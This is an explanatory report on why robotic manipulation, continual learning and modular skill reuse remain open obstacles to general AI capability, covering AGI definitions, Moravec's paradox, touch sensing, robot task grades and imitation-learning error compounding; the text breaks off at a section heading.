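# Robotics, continual learning and modular skill reuse as open bottlenecks to general AI capability

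## The three obstacles and what general capability means

Many researchers regard unsolved problems in robotics, continual learning and modular skill reuse as obstacles to general capability in artificial intelligence. General capability means competence across the range of tasks people can do, including tasks nobody prepared the system for. The problem in robotics is handling physical objects. Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge and skills over time while keeping and using the old. Modular skill reuse means using something learned for one purpose as part of something new.

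A new worker in a restaurant kitchen deals with all three obstacles in her first month, and people consider this ordinary. On the first day she picks up pans she has never held, some heavier than they look, without dropping them. Over the following weeks she gets faster at the stove and learns how the chef likes things done, without forgetting how to ride a bicycle. When the chef adds a dish she has never cooked, she cuts the fennel with the knife skills she learned on onions instead of learning to chop again.

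Compared with the kitchen worker, the leading AI systems of late 2026 have a strange mix of abilities. In the announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that its newest flagship model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and has helped to solve long-standing open problems. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes demonstrations in which the model laid out printed circuit boards and put working web applications online from a written request. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes a task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Most of these figures come from OpenAI itself, and some results are much weaker, such as 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers the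 automation of multi-step workflows. Still, mathematics and programming no longer look like the hard part. None of these tests involves handling physical objects or getting better at a job over several months, which the kitchen worker does routinely and which account for much of the remaining debate about general capability.

### Weights, training and use

A neural network holds what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers (many billions of them in a large model) that determine what output the network gives for each input. Training sets these numbers. A program feeds the network an example, measures how wrong the output is with a single figure called the loss, L, and then moves every weight w a little in the direction that makes the loss smaller:

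new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss with respect to that one weight, and η is a small step size. The program repeats this update over an enormous number of examples. The developer then usually stops training and releases the model. A model whose weights no longer change once it is in use is called frozen. According to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), the models of 2025 could learn little from the people who used them because their weights were frozen.

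A developer can teach a finished model something new by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. The change lasts, but it alters the same weights, or numbers, that hold everything the model learned earlier, so it can damage that earlier learning. The developer can instead put the new information into the context window, which is the text, images and other input that the model can take into account at one time. The model can use the information immediately and its weights stay the same, but it retains none of the information once it is removed from the context window.

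A policy is the rule, usually a network or a program, that turns what an agent observes into what it does. A kitchen robot's policy might take in camera images and joint positions and output the next small movement of its fingers. Researchers often train policies by imitation learning. They record someone doing the task properly, frequently a person steering the robot by remote control, and adjust the weights until the policy's movements match the recorded ones. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This requires a reward that can be computed and a great many attempts, some of which end in failures such as a dropped pan.

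In this report, a skill is a stored behaviour with a known purpose and conditions for starting and stopping. Dicing, for example, starts with a vegetable on the board and a knife in the hand, and stops when the pieces are small enough. These conditions let a larger plan use dicing as one step. A network that has learned to make onion soup from beginning to end may well have something like dicing in its weights, but with no marked start or finish.

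The essay *Continual Learning* distinguishes memory from learning. A memory system stores and retrieves experiences, while a continual learner also changes what it can do because of them. The essay's example of missing memory is a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week. One could add an example of memory without learning, in which a robot keeps a perfect log of its watering but still overwaters the same fern every month.

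### What "bottleneck" can mean

A bottleneck is a missing ability that blocks or slows general capability even if everything else improves. Blocking general capability is very different from slowing it, but the two are easy to confuse. There are at least three claims to distinguish.

The most ambitious claim is that no system could have general capability without the ability. A single system that lacks the ability and does the tasks anyway would refute this. Until somebody builds one, the claim has to be tested by argument, and *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026), a preprint by a lawyer in New Delhi, offers a usable standard. A property counts as necessary only if its absence would keep a system from meeting the definition of general intelligence across some non-trivial class of domains, and only if any general intelligence would need it, not just the human kind. People have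 hands, learn all their lives and recombine their skills, but under the second condition that alone does not make these traits necessary. The condition is hard to apply because, as Bakshi concedes, people are the only general intelligence available for study, and a sample of one cannot by itself show which human traits intelligence requires.

A more modest claim is that the ability will arrive eventually, but last, and so determines when general capability is reached. One can test this claim by asking whether general capability would come sooner if this one problem were solved tomorrow. It would not if another problem took longer to solve.

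Nobody can run that experiment, so we have to rely on estimates of how hard each gap is to close, such as those Khoja and Hiscott made in October 2025. They distinguished between business-as-usual engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, and a paradigm shift on the scale of the pretrained transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They thought weaknesses in vision, hearing, speed, working memory and factual accuracy needed only business-as-usual engineering. Continual learning was the only gap they thought required a breakthrough, so if they are right, it will determine how soon AI reaches general capability.

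These are judgements based on thin evidence. *Continual Learning* is more pessimistic about the same lack of progress. It concludes that where performance has never risen above zero, there is no trend to extrapolate, so nobody can say when the breakthrough will come. Khoja and Hiscott also don't address the difficulty of robotics, because their definition of general intelligence doesn't include physical abilities.

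Finally, engineers may be able to work around a missing ability by using extra time or other resources. This claim is the easiest to test, by building the workaround and recording how its resource use and error rate change as tasks get longer and less familiar. If both stay flat, the missing ability is only an inconvenience. If they climb without limit, the ability is necessary for long enough tasks. For example, if the kitchen worker forgot everything overnight, she could keep a notebook and read it each morning. This would take five minutes in her first week, but after two years it would take until lunch unless she found a better way to keep notes.

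### Definitions of general capability

Whether general capability requires overcoming a given obstacle depends on how one defines general capability, and there is no agreed definition. A system that has it is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree* quotes a researcher, Johnson, who says that AGI "has a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". The published definitions support her view, because they differ on the points that matter for robotics, continual learning and skill reuse.

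*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It tests ten broad abilities, each worth a tenth of the total score. These are derived from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up by finding which test scores rise and fall together. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, which the paper describes as the capability to continually learn new information.

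In the storage tests, an evaluator teaches the model something, such as an arbitrary named cipher or a three-step procedure for cleaning a certain kind of dataset. The model then goes through 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experience. In a new session, with external tools switched off, the evaluator asks for the cipher or gives the model a dataset to clean. A frozen model that starts each session with an empty context window cannot pass, however clever it is. GPT-5's zero therefore mostly reflects how the models of 2025 worked. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project page, so the score is old and should not be treated as a measurement of current systems.

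Under equal weighting, a zero in one ability lowers the total score by only ten points. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could then earn nine points for processing speed while retaining nothing from one session to the next, and asks whether anyone would call it generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this objection. They say that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile alongside the total.

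*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies a different formula, the geometric mean, to the same results. In an ordinary average, (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n, a high score can make up for a low one, but a single zero makes the geometric mean, (x₁ × … × xₙ)^(1/n), zero. In working memory, GPT-5 scored 100 for text, 0 for sound, 25 for images and 50 for combinations of these. The ordinary average of these scores is 43.8 and the geometric mean is given as 1.9 (a strict calculation gives 0, so the paper presumably replaces zeros with a small positive number). A strict geometric mean of GPT-5's ten headline scores would also be 0, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. The ordinary average is appropriate if other strengths can offset a gap, and the geometric mean if every ability is necessary, but the formulas themselves are not evidence for either view.

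Hendrycks and colleagues make a related complaint about workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". Their main example is the use of very long context windows in place of stored memory. The paper claims, without measurements, that this is expensive, overloads the model's attention and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch from their list of abilities because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its actuators or sensors. A model can earn credit for looking at a picture of a suitcase and identifying the path the zipper should follow, but not for closing the suitcase. The closest thing to manual work on the list is moving a mouse pointer. The list also barely covers skill reuse. One point in a hundred goes to remembering a named procedure and carrying it out on cue, and no ability on the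 list involves combining learned procedures into new ones.

François Chollet, who devised the ARC family of puzzle tests, proposed a different measure in 2019. In Bakshi's summary, the measure is how efficiently a system acquires skills, that is, how little experience it needs to become competent at something new. A large stock of existing skills does not count in itself. Skill reuse is close to central, since a learner that can build a new skill from old parts should need less experience than one that starts from scratch. Retention matters less, because a system that mastered every new game in ten minutes and forgot it by the next day could apparently do very well. A body is optional, since an unfamiliar pan would serve as a test just as well as an unfamiliar puzzle, though the ARC tests themselves take place on a screen. On the latest, ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*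 reports a score of either 62.7% or 99.9% for Astra, depending on the software around the model.

OpenAI's Charter, as quoted by Business Standard, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because the definition says "most", a system could qualify without outperforming cooks or plumbers. Only results matter under this definition, so a system that did a lawyer's work by rereading ten thousand pages of notes each morning would get full credit for the work, although Hendrycks and colleagues would give it zero for storage. Continual learning therefore matters only as much as the work requires it, which may be a lot, since some professional work runs for months or years.

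Google DeepMind's older scheme of AGI levels excludes physical skill more explicitly. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that it covers "a wide range of non-physical tasks". The company's newer framework, from Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), is less clear on this point. It divides general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties, with learning and memory as separate entries. The public announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), describes one faculty, generation, as producing outputs such as text, speech and actions. In an outside summary, also titled *Measuring progress toward AGI*, arxiviq takes this to include motor control, which would make physical skill part of one faculty out of ten.

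Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "Replacement AI" for a system that can also do physical work. They define it as AI that performs almost all tasks more effectively and affordably than people do, and they distinguish it from AGI. General capability in the broad sense, meaning competence across the range of tasks people can do, is closer to Replacement AI than to their AGI. Because those tasks include cooking and plumbing, general capability by definition requires the ability to handle objects. This doesn't settle whether a system without hands could do everything else, or how much less capable it would be for never having had them.

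## Why handling objects is hard for machines

Roboticists call the handling of objects manipulation. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a robot's ability to perceive its surroundings, plan a task, generate suitable actions and control its hands or tools to change something in the world. It differs from locomotion, which is moving the robot's own body by walking, rolling or flying, and from navigation, which is getting to a chosen place without hitting anything. A machine can be very good at moving itself and poor at handling objects. Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025) reports that many humanoid robots still struggle to pick up a glass of water, while others do backflips.

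A backflip involves a floor and the robot's own body, whose weight and joints its engineers have measured. The robot has much less information about a glass it has to pick up. Reaching for the glass also requires more precision. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research institute Epoch AI, points out that a robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

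### What goes wrong when a robot touches something

Once the fingers reach the glass, the robot has to control force as well as position. Suppose two fingers press on opposite sides of an object of mass m, each with force N. Friction holds the object up only if

2μN ≥ mg

where g is the strength of gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction, which is low for slippery surfaces. A 300-gram glass with μ = 0.5 needs about 3 newtons from each finger. If soapy water lowers μ to 0.1, it needs about 15. Too little force drops the glass and too much breaks it, and for a ripe tomato the gap between the two is narrow.

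A camera image doesn't reliably reveal an object's mass (m) or coefficient of friction (μ). A full milk carton, for example, looks just like an empty one. People have to guess, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, describes research by Roland Johansson at Umeå University on how they judge what an object is made of, predict the force they will need and quickly adjust when they are wrong. A robot's policy has to do something similar for objects the robot has never held. Jin (2026), in *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*, lists mass, friction and softness among the many properties that vary between objects or scenes, and argues that even a slight change can turn a task from the training data into an unfamiliar one.

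Soft and flexible objects add another difficulty because their shape changes. Six numbers can describe a rigid block's position and orientation, but no short list can describe a crumpled towel. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, observes that a block can only lie on one of its six sides, whereas a towel can bunch up in countless ways. A cable twists and sags while the robot pushes it, so the robot has to keep correcting its plan.

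Some tasks also allow very little error. In 2025, Holson estimated from videos that robots trained on human demonstrations were accurate to about 1–3 cm. That is accurate enough for folding towels but far too imprecise for putting a key in a lock. A slightly misaligned key can also jam, and pushing harder makes the jam worse.

Finally, many mistakes in handling objects are permanent. A robot can't undo dropping an egg the way it can turn back after a wrong turn in a corridor. Rivière and Denain consider cooking particularly hard for this reason, since the food keeps cooking while the robot corrects an error. Permanent mistakes also make learning by trial and error laborious, because somebody has to clean up and reset the scene after each failure.

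Robot hands are still limited. Brooks notes that the usual hand is a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s, and that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. According to Song and colleagues, two-finger grippers are easy to control but can do little with an object once they hold it. Hands with many jointed fingers can turn an object or use a tool, but they need better sensors and much more complicated control. Soft hands mould themselves around whatever they grip, which makes it harder to work out exactly where the object is.

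### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This contrast is now called Moravec's paradox, and people usually extend it to manual dexterity. Posa (2025), in *Physical Learning for Robotics*, applies it to robots that cannot match a toddler's dexterity.

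Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make them extremely good at it. Abstract reasoning is not intrinsically difficult, but it evolved recently, so people are still bad at it.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thinks this explanation is broadly right but incomplete, because basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds the condition that being better at the skill must have greatly helped an animal survive and reproduce. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes, while recording the connections in a brain would take about 100 million megabytes, so evolution can't have encoded motor skills directly in the brain. On Erdil's account, it produced a very good learning method and a body suited to it, and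 each child then does the learning. He suggests that such skills look easy because nearly everyone ends up about equally good at them.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he objects that nobody has tested it by comparing how hard a fair sample of tasks is for people and for machines. Researchers instead remember the interesting cases, such as chess and football, and ignore the many tasks that are easy for both (judging how bright a picture is) or hard for both (predicting share prices). The tasks that remain are bound to be easy for one and hard for the other. He adds that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning transformed it around 2012, so robotics could change just as suddenly.

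Narayanan is right that the paradox is not an established law. But Erdil did use it to predict, in December 2024, that AI would automate mathematics and software engineering before the work of plumbers, mechanics and surgeons. Progress since then, including GPT-6 Astra's results, fits that order. The prediction was not especially daring, since language models were already improving quickly in both mathematics and software engineering, and one successful prediction does little to explain why manipulation is hard.

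*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, a company that trains general-purpose robot models, explains the paradox more simply, as a shortage of data. The web is full of text, but people don't write down how to move an arm to scrub a greasy pan, because they all know how already and can't put it into words. If this is right, more recordings of physical work will close much of the gap, whereas Erdil's account suggests that machines also need better ways of learning from them.

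### How small failure rates add up

Most household jobs have many steps, so even a fairly reliable robot can fail most of the time on a long one. Suppose that making a sandwich takes ten steps, and that a robot completes each step correctly 95% of the time. Its chance of completing all ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so it spoils four sandwiches in ten. Now suppose the robot notices every failure and may try the failed step once more. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The chance of a finished sandwich becomes

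(1 − 0.0025)¹⁰ ≈ 0.975

The robot's hands are no better than before, yet it now spoils only one sandwich in forty.

The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard and that steps fail independently. More importantly, it assumes that the robot notices every failure, that no failure does lasting damage, and that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. These assumptions often don't hold for real robots. A robot that missed the knife because of a reflection will probably miss it again, and a torn slice of bread can't be mended. If the robot can notice and retry only half of its failures, its chance of success on each step is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.974, and its chance of finishing the sandwich falls to about 77%. Without any retries, a robot would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time to finish 99% of its sandwiches.

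### The teleoperation test

A robot may fail at a task because of its body or its policy. Roboticists can often tell which by using teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. If the person can wash a pan this way, the robot's arms, hands and cameras are good enough for the task, and its failure to do it alone is due to the policy.

Hardware limited Physical Intelligence's robot on two of the tasks the company attempted in 2025. The robot could not turn a shirt sleeve the right way out because its gripper was too wide to fit inside, a problem that no amount of training could have fixed. It also could not peel an orange with its gripper alone, but it could when the researchers gave it a metal tool.

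When a person steering a robot fails at a task, the result is harder to interpret than a success, because the controls may be at fault rather than the robot. Holson points out that the equipment for steering robots usually conveys no force from the wrist and no sense of touch, and gives little control over the fingers beyond opening and closing them, so someone may fail to thread a needle even with a good robot. An operator who succeeds once in five slow attempts has shown that the hardware can do the task, but hasn't shown that it can keep doing it all day.

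The test is also useful in arguments about touch, because an operator who completes a task by sight alone shows that it can be done without touch.

### Does dexterity need a sense of touch?

Brooks, who co-founded the robot-vacuum company iRobot, argues in his September 2025 essay that humanoid robots will not become dexterous through the training that leading companies give them. By then, Figure and Tesla had both announced that they would teach robots manual skills largely from video of people at work, which Brooks thinks leaves out most of what matters.

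Brooks argues that before neural networks learned to transcribe speech, label images and write text from huge collections of examples, engineers had put the data into a suitable form. He therefore disputes the conclusion many people drew from these successes, that enough data will teach a network anything. For speech, engineers split the sound into short frames and frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed to preserve what a human listener needs. For images, they kept neighbouring pixels together and used a network design inspired by the visual system of cats and monkeys. For text, they used writing, which people had invented to store language. There is no comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

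People depend heavily on touch to handle objects. Brooks cites an estimate that the hairless skin of the hand has about 17,000 pressure-sensitive receptors, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. Some of them detect the vibrations of an object starting to slip, which is the warning a robot needs to avoid dropping a wet glass. In a video from Johansson's laboratory, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetized, she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long.

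Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called useful humanoids "a few-years-away problem" in March 2025, according to Scientific American. Both men have a financial interest in the question. Nvidia sells the chips that such robots run on, and Brooks's current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid companies for investment.

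The match experiment is less decisive than it looks, because the woman did eventually light the match, though she was slow and clumsy without feeling in her fingertips. But she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles, which is more than many robots can do.

A stronger challenge to Brooks came from his colleague Holson, who in September 2025 published an "Olympics" of fifteen household tasks for humanoid robots. He chose many of them because he thought they would require better hands or a sense of touch. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that a Physical Intelligence robot completed eleven of them within months, including spreading peanut butter and using a key. The robot had no force sensors, but its wrist cameras showed how its rubber fingers bent and how the bread squashed under the knife, and the policy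 could infer the forces from those images. Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had thought home robots were at least fifteen years away and now says they are at least six years away.

These results count against Brooks's claim that visual data alone "can't possibly be enough", at least for tasks in which the effects of force are visible. They don't show that a camera can replace touch when the hand hides the object, as when someone feels for keys in a pocket. They don't show reliable dexterity either. Physical Intelligence reports an average success rate of 52% across its tasks, with less than nine hours of new data collected for most of them. Holson warns that changing the table, the lighting or the sock might make the robot fail.

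Other researchers want to give robots a sense of touch. Brooks praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed to it, about 10 cm from their own. The robot hand copies the person's finger movements and records what its touch sensors detect, while the person feels the forces on the finger joints. The recordings pair movement with touch, although Brooks concedes that they capture only a small part of what people feel. Jin lists predictions of contact and touch signals among the data that future robot models may need. Touch sensors are still more delicate and expensive than cameras, which gives companies a practical reason to find out how much robots can do with cameras alone.

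### What robots could do in February 2026

The most careful survey of actual performance is Rivière and Denain's, published in February 2026. They chose fourteen tasks and looked for the best autonomous robot at each, whatever its shape. They left out robots that follow a fixed script or are controlled by a person, which excludes most industrial robots now in use. For each task they considered reliability, speed, cost and transfer, meaning the ability to perform well on objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data.

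They then gave each task one of five grades. "Early research stage" means robots have shown only fragments of the task. "Significant limits in lab" means robots have shown individual skills, but under severe restrictions. "Validated in lab" means robots have shown most of the required abilities with reasonable reliability in controlled conditions. "Pilot deployment" means real use within a limited area or role, and "production deployment" means commercial use with proven economic value.

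| Grade | Industrial tasks | Household tasks | Navigation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Assembling IKEA furniture | Cooking simple meals | None |
| Significant limits in lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects precisely | Watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash | None |
| Validated in lab | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom | None |
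| Pilot deployment | None | None | Transporting a person inside a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Picking and placing varied items | None | Manoeuvring underwater |

Robot navigation is much further along than object handling. Autonomous wheelchairs carry passengers at Narita Airport in Japan, wheeled robots and drones deliver meals in a few cities, and small submarines inspect the seabed down to 300 metres. No household task had reached even pilot deployment.

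Warehouse picking is the only manipulation task with the top grade. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robotic arm, moves items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people. Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed said such systems are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. Much of this success is due to the setting, because the task is simple and the company can design the warehouse around the robot. Vulcan works in an area without people and calls for help when it can't handle an item.

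Laundry is harder because cloth is soft and clothes vary. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with 99.4% success and at about 60% of a person's speed. DYNA's robots also folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the clients' quality checks. But towels and napkins are all much alike, and no company was yet selling a robot that could fold a family's mixed laundry.

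Robots' performance at precise insertion depends heavily on the object. One research robot inserted four types of rigid connector, including USB and HDMI, with 100% success, but took 27 seconds for each. The battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed for plugging flexible cables into battery packs. ByteDance's robot threaded shoelaces through eyelets with 83% success, taking about five times as long as a person. Google DeepMind's robot succeeded only 70% of the time on an easy version of shoe-lacing and 40% on a messy one, even with thousands of demonstrations. None of these robots had connected cables inside a PC case, where it is hard to see and there is little room for a hand.

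For the tasks at the bottom of the table, robots had done only parts of the job. A robot at Berkeley held up shelf planks while a person did all the screwing. Robots had grilled meat and made peanut butter sandwiches, but people had cut the ingredients beforehand for the most capable of these robots. Only specialized kitchen machines had made pasta or a salad, and no robot had used cooking skills it already had to learn a new recipe from a few demonstrations.

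### Why transfer matters more than speed

Most of these robots are slow, typically taking three to ten times as long as a person. Rivière and Denain do not think speed is the main obstacle. A household robot can spend half an hour on the laundry while its owner is at work, and an industrial robot can work twenty hours a day.

The argument is stronger for homes than for factories. A robot that works twenty hours a day at a third of a person's speed produces about 83% of what a worker does in an eight-hour shift. At a tenth of a person's speed, it produces only 25% and would have to be very cheap to be worth buying.

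Poor transfer is harder to work around. Most demonstrations show a robot trained for one task with particular objects in a particular place. A robot that can open only one lock is useless to anyone with a different lock, and ordinary factory machinery is faster and more reliable at repeating a single movement thousands of times. Warehouses can cope with limited transfer because their owners control the surroundings. People at home buy new pans, move the furniture and leave food to dry on the plates, and nobody wants to retrain a robot every time.

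Laundry and tidying got better grades than most household tasks, partly because Physical Intelligence had shown some transfer. One of its models folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and an earlier one tidied bedrooms in homes outside its training data, though often not at the first attempt. Rivière and Denain found no reliable transfer for the hardest tasks. Holson says from experience that each step towards reliable transfer takes about ten times as much data.

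### Deployments and trials since February

Reports from the following months give little reason to change these grades. According to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026), Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage boxes) for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract. The figure should be treated with some caution because it comes from a firm that sells market research. Even if it is accurate, carrying standard boxes around a warehouse is no harder than the picking that already had the top grade, so the work is better evidence that a humanoid can earn money than that robots have become more dexterous.

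*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, April 2026) still treated robots that can do most manual work as hypothetical. *Bodies, Brains and the Real World* (Shimel, August 2026), an industry review, describes humanoids as moving from laboratory demonstrations to "bounded commercial deployment". It proposes judging them by whether customers keep paying for useful work "without a human quietly standing behind the curtain". This is a sensible standard, since remote operators still help some robots that companies present as autonomous. Loki Robotics, for example, ran its cleaning robots in offices and on campuses for six months but acknowledged that many unusual situations needed teleoperation.

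Independent trials would be better evidence than company videos, but they are scarce. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that testing robots requires either large-scale simulation or real hardware, plus people to reset the scene after each attempt. In RoboArena, a project in which volunteers compare pairs of robot policies, some teams signed up to judge policies but often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. In mid-2026 The Robot Report noted that the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA had just introduced a test for humanoid robots and that NIST, the US standards agency, had proposed another.

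## How robots are trained and how far their skills transfer

The Physical Intelligence robots that folded laundry and spread peanut butter run on vision-language-action models, which are networks that take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Developers hope that one such network, trained on many tasks, will also handle tasks, homes and robots that were not in its training data. So far these networks handle some of them, and how many depends heavily on what counts as new.

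### From camera images to movements

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Physical Intelligence model of the same name in detail. The model has about five billion weights, of which about four billion come from Gemma 3, a vision-language network that Google had already trained on images and text. Gemma can connect the word "spoon" with a picture of a spoon before any robot training starts, so the robot recordings can be used mainly to teach movement.

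A smaller network of 860 million weights, the action expert, produces the movements. It starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into a plan of 50 small movements, which lasts one second on most of the company's robots. Starting from random numbers means it can produce one of the demonstrated movements rather than their average. If half the demonstrators reached round a cup on the left and half on the right, the average movement would knock the cup over. The robot makes the first 15 or 25 movements of the plan, and the model then makes a new plan from fresh images.

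Much of the training data comes from teleoperation, with a computer recording the camera images and every movement. Training then adjusts the weights, θ, to maximize the average over all recordings of

log π_θ(a | o, C)

Here a stands for the movements the operator made, o for the recent camera images and joint positions, and C for the instruction and anything else in the prompt. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded movements as probable as possible.

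A general model of this kind has usually needed fine-tuning to do any one task well. In late 2025 Physical Intelligence extended this approach with π\*0.6, a set of specialist models for jobs such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. These improved through reinforcement learning on the robots' own attempts as well as by copying people.

Some developers start from a network that generates video instead of one that describes images. A network that can predict how a towel will look after someone lifts one corner has learned something about how towels behave, and the policy then only has to find the movements that lead from the current image to the predicted one. Ai and colleagues add a version of this to π0.7. A separate image generator produces pictures of what the robot's cameras should show a few seconds later or at the end of the current step, and the policy receives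 them as part of its prompt. Training was much faster with these pictures, but generating each new set takes 1.25 seconds on four high-end graphics processors.

Simulated robots are a cheaper source of practice than real ones. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) explains that simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but is notoriously unreliable for manipulation. The simulator has to accurately model friction and tiny changes in the shape of whatever the gripper is pressing. An error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop a glass of water, so a policy that does well in simulation may fail in a kitchen.

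### Why copied movements drift off course

A policy trained only on good demonstrations has no examples of what to do after a mistake. For example, an operator demonstrating how to pick up a mug may always approach it from a sensible position. If the robot drifts two centimetres to one side, its cameras show a scene that is not in the recordings. Its next movement is then more likely to be wrong, which takes it further from the recorded scenes.

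A short calculation shows how bad this can get. Suppose that a task has T steps and that the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as the situation resembles the demonstrations. In the worst case it never recovers from its first mistake, so a mistake at step t spoils that step and all the later ones. The expected number of mistaken steps is then at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

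This grows with the square of T, and researchers usually give the limit as εT². Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published the result in 2010, and in 2011 they published a remedy with Geoffrey Gordon. They let the policy run, had an expert supply the right action for the situations it reached, and retrained it on those corrections. A policy that has learned to recover loses only a few steps to each mistake, so the expected number grows with εT.

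With ε = 0.0001 and T = 100, εT² is 1 and εT is 0.01. The first policy may make up to one mistaken step per attempt, while the second makes about one in every hundred attempts, not counting the few extra steps each recovery takes.

The difference grows with the length of the task. Some kitchen tasks in the π0.7 tests take up to five minutes. At 50 movements a second and 25 movements per plan, a five-minute task takes 600 plans. With T at 600, εT² is 36 and εT is 0.06. If the model chose every movement separately, T would be 15,000. Planning half a second at a time therefore helps, although the robot cannot react to a slipping cup until the next plan.

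These figures are upper limits rather than forecasts, because many small errors in folding a towel do no harm, and human operators also make errors and correct them on camera. But the calculation explains why developers value recordings that look like poor teaching material. The π0.7 training data includes failed attempts by earlier models and attempts in which a person took over from the robot halfway through.

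### The 100,000-year gap

Corrections help a robot only in situations similar to the corrected ones, so a robot meant to work in any kitchen needs highly varied recordings. Such recordings are far scarcer than text, and Physical Intelligence explains Moravec's paradox by this scarcity.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, measures the shortage of robot training data in years. Using a conversion from Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, he estimates that a person would need around 100,000 years to read and view the text and images that train a large vision-language model. A rough check on text alone gives a similar number. If a model trains on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), or about 11 trillion words, someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 86,000 years to read them. The largest teleoperation dataset reported by August 2025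 held about one year of recordings and had taken almost that long to collect. Goldberg wrote that at this rate, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years.

He was not making a serious forecast. The number compares the sizes of two datasets and doesn't measure how much practice a robot needs. Children learn to handle a cup within a few years. There is also no reason to think that an hour of reading is worth the same as an hour of washing up.

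Goldberg points out that video does not record the exact movements of the fingers in three dimensions, and that computer vision cannot yet recover them precisely enough to train a robot. This limits how much online video can help fill the gap, even though YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of it.

Goldberg proposes putting robots to work sooner by combining learned models with traditional engineering, such as explicit geometry and motion planning. The robots can then collect data while doing commercial work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of recordings in four years as its robots sorted more than 100 million packages. That is many times more than the one-year dataset, but all of it shows packages. Goldberg expects such companies to expand gradually into related tasks, and he accepts that purely learned models will win in the end.

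### Generalist's case for scale

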